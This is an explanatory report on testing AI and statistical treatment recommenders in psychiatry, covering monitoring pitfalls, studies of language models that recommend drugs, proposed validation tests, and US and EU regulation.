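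| Who gets therapy | Recoveries | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the cut | 400 | 0.60 |
| The 500 with the better outlook | 300 | 0.74 |
| The 500 with the worse outlook | 375 | 0.58 |

Giving therapy to the patients with the better outlook raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.74, which would look like an improvement to a manager who monitors only the AUC. But giving the same places to the other group would produce 75 more recoveries. The clinic needed to know who would benefit from therapy, and the model predicted only who would recover.

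A calibration check would give some warning, because the model predicted 30% recovery in the long-term group and only 10% recovered. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting like this one, a model can stay perfectly calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment made no difference. But the clinic could easily misread the warning and correct the prediction to 10%. The model would then be well calibrated again, and the case for denying these patients therapy would look even stronger.

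### What monitoring can show without randomisation

Routine monitoring can show whether the data are arriving, how many alerts staff receive, how well the scores rank patients under current care, and whether clinicians act on the predictions. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021. Such checks are enough to expose a model that fails as badly as the original sepsis model did, without a trial.

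Accuracy measures cannot show whether patients would have done better without the model. A rise in the AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on who used to receive the treatment and whether the model predicts a good or bad outcome. Tracking patients' outcomes is better than tracking accuracy alone, but other changes at the clinic can affect those outcomes too. McCarthy and colleagues needed two comparison groups to correct for such changes, and for most outcomes the groups' trends already differed slightly before the patients were flagged.

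A treatment recommender would be even harder to monitor. If clinicians nearly always prescribed its first choice, the clinic would soon have few recent patients on any other drug. Those few would probably be unusual, perhaps because they had already tried the recommended drug without success or had another illness that ruled it out. Comparing them with everyone else would therefore be of little use in judging whether the recommendations were right.

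Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour impact trials that randomise clinicians, as the AID-ME trial did. These are easiest to run before everyone has the model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both sepsis models without showing staff the scores, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Veterans Affairs introduced REACH VET nationally within months of its pilot. If it had started the programme at its 141 facilities in random order over a year or two, the facilities still waiting would have provided a fair comparison for suicide attempts, but there would probably still have been too few deaths to determine whether the programme saves lives.

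## Studies of language models as treatment recommenders

A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients at least knows which model it tested. This is harder to know with general language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text, and people use them for many tasks, including choosing an antidepressant. A doctor or patient describes the case in ordinary words, and the model recommends a treatment.

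### Why language models are harder to test

Chekroud and colleagues' antipsychotic models were developed on known trials, so any patient outside those trials counted as new. It is harder to tell which cases are new to a language model, because its training text may include guidelines, trial reports and case studies, and outsiders usually cannot search it. If the text includes a published test case and its answer, the model can score well by recalling the answer. Researchers call this form of data leakage contamination, and they cannot fix it by redoing the cross-validation because the supplier trained the model.

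The supplier can also replace the model soon after a test. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' health questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 between 1 and 22 April 2026. OpenAI had last updated GPT-5.3 on 16 March and released the successor family, GPT-5.5, on 23 April. When the researchers returned in August to test ChatGPT's new health feature, ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-5.4. They had to rely on OpenAI's release notes to find out whether GPT-5.3 had changed.

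Even on the same day, researchers and patients may get different answers. Most researchers send questions through a programming interface (API), which is faster than typing them into the app. With GPT-5.3, the ChatGPT app asked the user for more information in 76% of answers, compared with 54% through the API. With GPT-5.4, the difference reversed: 52% in the app and 77% through the API.

The medical content depended less on the route. When Pu and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 the same question twice by the same route, the two answers shared about 65% of the medical concepts that either one added, compared with about 62% for answers from different routes. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the question, so a test that runs each case only once can mislead.

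### Choosing drugs for invented patients

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 studies of general language models, found in a search up to March 2026. Of these, 37 used vignettes or simulations and only seven were prospective.

In an early study, *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. They generated 50 vignettes from the frequencies of illnesses and treatments in hospital records, so these exact cases could not have been in the training text. Three experts ranked the five best and five worst drugs to try next for each patient. The model listed its own five best, with or without an excerpt from an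 American treatment guideline in the prompt. Twenty-seven clinicians who treat bipolar disorder judged some of the same cases.

| | Experts' top drug ranked first | Experts' top drug among the five | At least one poor choice among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with guideline | 51% | 95% | 12% |
| Model alone | 23% | 91% | 11% |
| Community clinicians | 23% | 58% | 22% |

The 51% is less precise than it looks. Perlis and colleagues ran each vignette 20 times and calculated a three-point margin of error, as if they had 1,000 separate cases. But they had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so repeated runs added little information. With 50 independent cases, the margin is about 14 points. The model's lead over the clinicians is large enough to hold even with this wider margin.

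The guideline text more than doubled how often the model matched the experts' top choice. Only the unaided model ever listed two poor drugs together, but the guideline text did not reduce the share of lists with at least one. Perlis and colleagues suggest that the text made poor choices less likely, because GPT-4 had made them in 48% of cases in their earlier study of antidepressants. But that study used different cases, so it is fairer to compare the first two rows of the table.

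Later models do better on some related tasks. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, GPT-5.1 rated symptoms from interview transcripts slightly more accurately than the average of 108 mostly early-career clinicians. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with eight experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models were rated above the experts for appropriateness of treatment, but the strongest specialised medical model scored 37 percentage points below the experts on objective measures of clinical competence. A model can evidently write a good treatment plan without being good at the consultation that should come first.

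### Race, sex and wording

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing only the patient's race or sex. In the bipolar study, the model given the guideline picked the experts' top choice in 53% of runs for white men and 48% for Black women. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only 12 answers out of 250. The model answered each vignette five times per group, so different answers on as few as three vignettes could explain the difference. Perlis and colleagues also say it may be due to chance.

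*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) reports a test of four models on ten psychiatric cases, with the patient's race unstated, implied or stated. According to TechTarget, ChatGPT and a medical model called NewMes left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case described the patient as Black. Claude suggested guardianship for depression only when the case stated the patient's race. These would be serious errors in a clinic, but with only ten cases, some of the differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

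The results of a much larger Mount Sinai study, published in April 2025, are less likely to be due to random variation. Its researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each rewritten for 32 kinds of patient, and collected 1.7 million recommendations. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the models sometimes changed the urgency, tests or treatment they recommended even though the clinical details were identical.

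A model's advice can also depend on whether a case is written in the first or third person. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* concerns brain aneurysms, where the choice is between operating and waiting. Gemini recommended intervention significantly more often than a team of specialists when the case was in the third person, but not when it was in the patient's first person. ChatGPT favoured intervention more than the specialists did however the case was written, and Claude showed no significant preference either way. A recommender tested on doctors' notes may therefore behave differently when patients use it directly.

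### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

Suppose drugs A and B would each help 40% of a group of patients, and experts prefer A. A model that always picks A would agree with the experts every time and one that always picks B never would, although either drug would help the same number of patients.

Experts probably don't know which drug will work best for the patient in a vignette. Models built on thousands of real outcomes can barely predict this, and the three bipolar experts often disagreed with each other. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.10 to 0.22. The model given the guideline had a kappa of 0.31 with the experts' combined ranking. A combined ranking is easier to match because it averages out individual differences, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model was better than the experts.

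A model can also agree with clinicians without distinguishing between patients. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, ChatGPT-4 recommended antidepressants every time for a depression vignette. Many clinicians would agree, but a model could give the same advice from the diagnosis alone.

Agreement with experts is more informative about drugs to avoid, because experts can base those judgements on known harms. But the bipolar study counted a drug as poor even if only one of the three experts had listed it, so some of the model's errors may have been reasonable choices.

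### Predicting remission in real patients

*Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* tests language models against patient outcomes rather than opinions. The researchers wrote summaries of 390 patients at a South Korean hospital who had taken one of 12 antidepressants. They then asked OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to predict whether each patient would be in remission at week 12. Of the 390 patients, 142 (36%) were in remission at that point.

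Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a balanced accuracy of 67%. Conventional models that the researchers built from the same dataset scored between 61% and 74%, so Claude roughly matched them without any training on these patients.

But the 67% is probably too high. The summaries included the average dose over all 12 weeks, which nobody could know when making the prediction. Doctors may raise the dose when a patient is not improving, so the average can reveal part of the outcome. The summaries also included improvement by week two, which is known too late to help choose a first drug. The researchers tried 12 combinations of model, setting and prompt on the same 390 patients before reporting the best. The best prompt, which added a summary of published research, was right about 256 patients, only two more than the same model with a plain prompt.

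Contamination is also possible. The researchers left papers by the dataset's contributors out of that summary but could not remove them from the models' training text. The hospital had finished recruiting in 2017, so that text may include published findings about what predicted remission in these same patients.

Other changes to the prompt had larger effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted remission for 198 patients with the plain prompt, but for only 114 when the researchers told it to break the problem into smaller questions. Balanced accuracy fell only from 67% to 65%, so a reader who saw only the accuracy would not know that at least 84 patients received a different prediction.

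The paper recommends using the model to identify patients unlikely to remit, because 79% of the patients it predicted would not remit did not. But 64% of all the patients did not remit, so the rate was 15 percentage points higher in the group the model identified. Doctors rated the model's explanations 4.3 out of 5 for correctness on average, but they saw only the explanations for correct predictions. Explanations for wrong predictions might have been just as convincing.

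Adding patients' own words to the models has not improved predictions much so far. *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes* used messages between patients and therapists in online cognitive behavioural therapy. The text was slightly predictive, but may have added nothing once the model had the symptom scores. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026) reports a similarly weak result for predicting later depressive symptoms from childhood essays.

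Language models are better at recognising a response that has already happened than at predicting one. In *Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records*, one model had an AUC of 0.84 for identifying improvement from notes written 4 to 12 weeks after treatment began. Models like this could give clinics an inexpensive source of the local outcomes they need to recalibrate and monitor prediction models.

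### When the public uses the models

A model that does well on a complete written case may do worse when somebody has to describe the case to it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the participant would normally use at home, usually an internet search. Participants acted out medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, then listed possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

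| | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 95% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 35% |

In about a quarter of the cases, the model did not mention a relevant condition in the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In more than a quarter of the cases, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of their answer. The models usually suggested more than one condition, and participants were poor at choosing between them. People in the control group were significantly more likely than those using a model to name a relevant condition, and about as likely to choose the right action.

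Small differences in wording could lead to dangerous advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models usually passed multiple-choice medical questions on the same topics, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases. They also succeeded on different scenarios from the real people, so developers cannot rely on simulated patients to find the scenarios where real people will do badly.

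Patients may not notice bad advice, either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten lay people rated all three favourably.

None of the participants in Bean and colleagues' study was ill, and someone with severe depression might find it harder than they did to give a full account or weigh the options. Newer models may also draw out more information. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's health feature asked for more information in 91% of its answers in August 2026, but they did not test whether this helps people make better decisions.

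### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a system called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o when it was studied, to check clinicians' work. It reads the record during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal requires the clinician to read the advice before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the system across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. When GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, also graded visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, which is a reason to be wary of studies that use one language model to grade another.

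The AI group had fewer errors, but its patients did not clearly end up healthier. At follow-up, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The AI system used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

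After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI Consult (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the effect probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients were in the control group, and at another, 1,088 of 1,489 were in the AI group. The adjustment is sensible, but a result that depends so heavily on adjustment is weak evidence of benefit.

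Experts again rated the treatment plans more highly with AI Consult. They judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, and 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of these alerts and ignored 23%. As in PReDicT, some of the possible benefit was lost because clinicians did not act on the advice.

The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting an effect would be easier in a psychiatric trial because its main outcome is much more common. Researchers would need about 3,100 patients to detect a rise in remission from 40% to 45%, and more if they randomised clinicians. Neither Kenyan study tested the choice of psychiatric drugs.

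### Which findings apply to current models

Developers have since replaced all the versions named here, so the error rates of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are poor estimates of how often a current model would choose the wrong drug. The more recent studies of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 measured symptom ratings and the consistency of health advice, not the choice of psychiatric treatment.

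Other findings depend less on which version of a model was tested. A better model will not make experts agree about how to treat bipolar depression, and their agreement would still not be evidence about outcomes. Patients will probably still leave out symptoms, though a model that asks better questions could reduce the harm. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

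### Does broad training help at a new clinic?

Language models might plausibly transfer between clinics better than conventional models. Nobody fits them to one trial's patients, raters or scanners, so they have less opportunity to learn the quirks of one site. They also don't need the same variables everywhere. Moving a conventional model from STAR*D to CAN-BIND-1 meant dropping every predictor the trials did not share, whereas a language model can read whatever notes a clinic keeps. Staff can also add local rules to the prompt, as Penda did with Kenyan guidelines.

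But Agweyu and colleagues point out that most of the training data come from high-income health systems, so the models may fit other places poorly. A language model also has no information about a clinic's response rate unless somebody supplies it, and response rates varied widely even between the antipsychotic trials.

The Kenyan trial offers a little support, because the estimated effect favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics and varied little between them. However, all 16 clinics belonged to one company, were in or around one city, and used the same record system. The estimates for individual clinics were also very imprecise.

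Researchers could run a stronger test on finished trials, such as the five antipsychotic trials. They would fix the model version and prompt in advance, then have the model estimate each patient's probability of response. If balanced accuracy within each trial were clearly above the 54% that Chekroud's models averaged, that would be good evidence that broad training helps. The model may have learned each trial's overall response rate from published reports, but those reports are unlikely to show which patients responded, so comparing patients within a trial limits the effect of contamination. Using unpublished trials would limit it further. The researchers should also check calibration in each trial.

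A model that suggested escitalopram to everyone would be perfectly consistent across sites, so a recommender needs to show more than consistency. Researchers could use trials that randomised patients between drugs to check whether the model's choices lead to better outcomes than giving everyone the drug that works best on average. If they did in trials from several countries, the model's advice would be useful across sites.

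## What an AI recommender should prove before and after deployment

Comparing a recommender with the drug that works best on average would show whether it adds anything to ordinary prescribing, but not whether it fails at a new clinic or gets worse after an update. Eight tests together cover the main failures researchers have found. The early tests use existing data, so they can rule out a poor model before anyone recruits a patient. Most of the tests have no established exact pass mark, so developers and clinics have to choose sensible ones, and should do so before they see any results.

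### A frozen model and a written plan

A team that tries enough models, outcomes or settings will usually find a combination that looks good. Varoquaux showed that standard analyses could reach 71% accuracy even on scrambled data. Developers should therefore settle everything that affects the advice before testing begins, including the cut-offs and how missing answers are handled. For a language model, this also includes the version, prompt, settings and any documents it can search. Developers should publish a dated plan that specifies which patients will be included, the main outcome, the main accuracy measure and every model they will test.

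The recommender passes if an outsider can run the same version and get the same results, and if the developers publish every result they planned to report. Running the same version is hard when a supplier can change the model without notice. The developers may need a contract that keeps the version available, or a model that the clinic can run on its own computers.

### Several external datasets

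A model may do well on one external test by luck, or because the new patients happen to resemble the old ones. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of death from COVID-19 tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was a respectable 0.77, but the ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. At another hospital, actual deaths could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice that number.

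Developers should test a recommender on at least three datasets from different trials or health systems, including one from a setting similar to the clinics that will use it. They should report accuracy and calibration separately for each dataset, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. A reasonable passing standard would be an AUC clearly above 0.5 in every dataset and predicted response rates within five percentage points of the actual rates, after at most a correction for the local base rate.

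Requiring a higher fixed AUC makes less sense. Van Calster and colleagues say that targets such as 0.7 or 0.8 have no scientific basis. They cite a test of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 in new datasets. About a third of that fall was because the new patients were more similar to one another, which lowers any model's AUC.

The datasets also need enough patients. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 to 200 in the smaller outcome group. The table shows how precise a measured AUC of 0.65 would be.

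| Patients in the test | 95% interval for the AUC |
|---|---|
| 50 responders, 50 non-responders | 0.54–0.76 |
| 100 responders, 100 non-responders | 0.57–0.73 |
| 200 responders, 200 non-responders | 0.60–0.70 |
| 500 responders, 500 non-responders | 0.62–0.68 |

With 100 responders and 100 non-responders, the true AUC could plausibly be as low as 0.57, close to useless, or as high as 0.73, among the better results in psychiatry. Checking calibration takes even more patients. In a test on 200 people, a true calibration slope of 1 could be measured as anything from about 0.5 to 1.5. The measured response rate would have a margin of error of about seven points, and checking the five-point limit takes nearly 400 patients.

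### A simple rule to beat

Most of a complicated model's accuracy may come from one obvious variable, such as the starting symptom score that dominated PETRUSHKA's fluoxetine model. Developers should therefore test every recommender against a rule that uses only the starting score, or only early improvement if the model uses week-two scores.

Net benefit is the best measure for this comparison because it reflects how clinicians weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose a service wants to send some patients straight to psychotherapy instead of guided self-help. Out of 1,000 patients, 400 would not recover with self-help. The service is willing to give psychotherapy to three people to reach one of these 400, so its threshold risk, *t*, is one in three. At that threshold, net benefit subtracts half a correct referral for each unnecessary one, since *t*/(1 − *t*) is 0.5.

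| Who gets psychotherapy | Correct referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 600 | 0.400 − 0.300 = 0.100 |
| The 460 most severely ill | 220 | 240 | 0.220 − 0.120 = 0.100 |
| The 460 the model selects | 240 | 220 | 0.240 − 0.110 = 0.130 |

The severity rule is no better than referring everyone. The model's advantage of 0.03 equals 30 more correct referrals per 1,000 patients, with no extra unnecessary ones. To pass, a model should beat both alternatives by more than the margin of error across the range of thresholds that clinicians would use. Even this model would narrowly fail in a test on 1,000 patients, because the margin around its gain over referring everyone would be about 31 per 1,000. With 4,000 patients, the margin would be about 16 per 1,000.

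The net benefit calculation assumes that psychotherapy helps the people who would not recover with self-help. If that assumption is wrong, a model can have a high net benefit and still send patients to a treatment that doesn't help them.

### Evidence that it chooses between treatments

That assumption needs its own test, on randomised trials of the same treatments that the developers did not use to build the model. The recommender passes if following its advice leads to better outcomes than giving everyone the treatment that works best on average, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, a standard the long-term Maastricht index would not have met.

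Few developers will have enough data. Luedtke's estimate is 300 patients per treatment, so a tool that ranks ten antidepressants would need at least 3,000 randomised patients. A developer with fewer could make a narrower claim, such as that the tool helps patients avoid the side effects they mind most. That claim doesn't require predicting who responds to which drug, and a trial can test it directly.

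### Silent running at the intended site

In silent running, the recommender works on a clinic's live records but nobody sees its advice. This can expose problems that don't appear in tidy research datasets, such as the original sepsis model's reliance on antibiotics that doctors had already ordered. Van Calster and colleagues, who recommend testing any model locally before use, give a similar example. A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. Its AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients matched on characteristics such as age and pain, and to 0.52 when they also matched details such as the scanner and the urgency of the request.

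Staff also record the same facts differently. In a study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% between clinicians, and the clinicians with high rates said they had asked more thoroughly. The recorded number of antidepressants a patient has already tried could easily vary between clinicians too.

To pass, the recommender should have the information it needs for nearly every patient when the clinician prescribes. After any correction for the local response rate, its predictions should be well calibrated and its net benefit should exceed that of the clinic's usual policy. A clinic with 80 responders a year needs 15 months to collect 100, so small clinics would do better to pool their results with similar clinics nearby.

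### An impact trial

Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better when clinicians have the recommender. PETRUSHKA showed that such trials are feasible, but its result was ambiguous. To avoid this, the control group should get everything the intervention group gets except the individual predictions. Randomising clinicians or whole clinics makes doctors less likely to apply what they learned from the tool to control patients, but the trial then needs more patients.

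The recommender passes if symptoms or everyday functioning improve, preferably as rated by people who do not know each patient's group. It does not pass if patients only stay on a drug for longer. The trial should also count suicide attempts, serious side effects and patients who leave care. Detecting a rise in remission from 40% to 50% requires about 770 individually randomised patients, and detecting smaller gains requires far more.

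### Monitoring with a rule for withdrawal

A clinic should decide before launch what would make it switch the recommender off and who has the authority to do it. Otherwise staff can explain away each bad result. Missing data, a sudden change in the drugs recommended, or a cluster of serious side effects should trigger an immediate pause.

Tracking the AUC alone is not enough. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 British and Irish operations between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC showed no steady decline, but it increasingly overestimated the death rate. At the start of the period it predicted 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%.

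The rule also has to suit the size of the clinic. Suppose staff pause the tool whenever the actual response rate differs from the predicted rate by at least ten points. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, about one check in five will trigger a false alarm if they check after every 50 patients, compared with about one check in 200 if they check after every 200 patients.

Good calibration can't rule out self-fulfilling predictions, so a large service should also withhold the tool from a small, randomly chosen group of clinicians. The recommender passes for as long as it stays within the agreed limits and patients whose clinicians have the tool do at least as well as those whose clinicians don't.

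### Retesting after updates

An update can change the advice for many patients while barely changing average accuracy. A new prompt changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions of remission in this way. Developers should therefore run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and count how often the recommended treatment changes. The cases should be unpublished, to avoid testing on cases the model may have seen in training. If the recommender is a language model, developers should run each case several times.

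Suppose an update changes the first-choice drug for 5% of patients. Even if every change cut the patient's chance of response by 20 percentage points, the overall response rate would fall by only one point, so an earlier trial would still be a good guide. If the update changed the choice for 40% of patients, the rate would fall by eight points under the same assumption. That could eliminate the benefit of a successful recommender, so the new version would need its own trial. An update doesn't need a new trial if it changes few choices, adds no dangerous ones, and loses no more accuracy than the plan allows.

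### Guidance for researchers

Researchers have written detailed guidance on reporting and judging these tests, but it is not law:

- TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model.
- PROBAST+AI is the tool that newer reviews often use to rate risk of bias.
- DECIDE-AI covers reports of the first small studies in live care, including how staff use the system.
- CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomised trials and asks researchers to state which version of the algorithm they used.

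Following these checklists makes a bad result easier to see but doesn't improve the model. A paper can satisfy every item and still report a recommender that helps no patients.

### What American rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To be exempt, software must not analyse scans or signals such as an EEG. It must use ordinary medical information, offer recommendations without directing the clinician's judgement, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

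| Psychiatric recommender | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Ranks depression treatments for a doctor and shows the studies behind the ranking | Probably not |
| Ranks depression treatments for a doctor without the full studies or the ones that best match the patient | Yes |
| Uses an MRI scan or EEG | Yes |
| Recommends a treatment directly to patients | Yes |

The second row is one of the agency's examples, and the first follows from a similar example about cancer drugs. A tool that names one antidepressant instead of giving a ranked list might also count as a device, because several antidepressants are usually appropriate. The definition depends on what the maker intends the software for, so a general chatbot can fall outside it even if patients ask it which antidepressant to take.

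The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for the advice. FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language, but it sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or number of datasets. A well-documented recommender that did badly in every external test could therefore reach doctors without FDA review.

Even for a device, review does not always involve a clinical study. On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc's app, which helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin (FDA, 2025). When UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, it described the app as the first medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable" and bases the clearance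 on software testing, usability studies and similarity to an earlier insulin product.

This sets little precedent for a language model that chooses treatments. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from the doctor's plan. The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

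According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), existing rules for therapy software without AI require well-controlled clinical trials. At the meeting on 6 November 2025, outside advisers considered a hypothetical prescription language model that would provide therapy for depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that they wanted trial participants who resembled real patients, and data on missed cases and harm. They doubted that people on a waiting list would make a good control group. For versions that worked without a clinician, they wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators.

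Their advice is not binding, and it concerned therapy rather than the choice of a drug. At the time, the agency had authorised no generative AI device for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, still found none among the 1,614 devices on the agency's AI list in September 2026.

In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that it poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. One idea, which RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes, is to evaluate these devices somewhat as authorities examine and license clinicians. Exams alone would be a poor test of a recommender for patients, as Bean and colleagues' study showed. By November, the agency had received hundreds of comments and was still planning its policy, according to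 Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The FDA lets companies submit a change-control plan for updates. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends describing the planned changes, how the company will test them and their possible effects. If the agency approves the plan, the company does not need a new application for each change. UpDoc's plan requires every automated test to pass and keeps the insulin calculation fixed. A company that builds its recommender on another company's language model would find such promises harder to keep.

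### What European rules require

EU law already requires a clinical evaluation of medical devices, though not necessarily a randomised trial. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, data quality control, technical documentation and human oversight. Those duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* (2026).

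Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* puts medical devices in the second group, which originally had a deadline of August 2027.

### Which tests no rule demands

Half of the eight tests have no real equivalent in these American and European rules. The others have only a partial one.

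| Test | Nearest legal requirement or official guidance |
|---|---|
| Frozen model and public plan | None for tests on existing data |
| Several external datasets | FDA recommends describing validation results, with no pass mark |
| Better than a simple rule | None |
| Chooses between treatments | None |
| Silent running at each site | None |
| Impact trial | Depends on the device; UpDoc's clearance involved no clinical study |
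| Monitoring with a rule for withdrawal | Device makers must report serious harm, but no rule says how inaccurate a model must become before a clinic stops using it |
| Retesting after updates | Device makers must test changes; exempt software has no equivalent rule |

A hospital or health insurer could fill many of these gaps by refusing to buy a recommender without the missing evidence.

### Can any model be called validated?

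Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated, because patients, measurements and medical practice differ between places and change over time. Even a model with good results in dozens of places might fail in the next one. They also question journals that require one external test with every new model, since this may encourage researchers to report only a favourable result.

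They are right about the word, but a clinic still has to decide whether to use the model, and a record of where the model has passed and failed is a much better basis for that decision than no record.

AI recommenders should pass external tests before local ones, because external tests can reject bad models quickly and with little effort. Existing trial records could reveal almost immediately a failure that a small clinic could take more than a year to discover. Some researchers would instead replace external validation with repeated testing at each site. Local tests show whether the model works for a clinic's own patients, which matters most to the clinic, and they should follow external tests because a model that passes elsewhere may still fail there.

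### Trials that outlast the model

Companies may replace a language model within months, before a trial of it has finished. The FDA reports that at its 2025 meeting, the policy researcher Diana Zuckerman said constantly changing systems were nearly impossible to evaluate. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen, who also spoke, wanted companies to analyse this drift before authorisation rather than after.

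Researchers can reduce this problem. A depression trial needs only about eight weeks of follow-up, so slow recruitment causes much of the delay. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult recruited thousands of patients within four months because a whole chain of clinics took part. Researchers can also test a recommender together with its update procedure, allowing new versions during the trial if they pass the retest on stored cases. The result would then apply to the recommender as it is updated under that procedure, instead of to one obsolete version.

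### The cost of waiting

Requiring evidence before use delays the benefits of a recommender that works. If a health service starts 10,000 patients a year on treatment for depression and a recommender would raise remission by five percentage points, each year of delay would mean 500 fewer remissions. But a recommender that lowered remission by five points would also mean 500 fewer remissions a year if the service immediately adopted it for all these patients, and without a trial nobody would know whether it was helping or harming them.

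The FDA is trying earlier access in a pilot called TEMPO, which includes conditions such as depression. The FDA says selected companies can offer devices without the usual authorisation while they collect data on how well the devices work. *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that two of the first four companies use generative AI. The data from the pilot could easily mislead unless they include a fair comparison group, as a simple before-and-after comparison would have done for the veterans' suicide programme.

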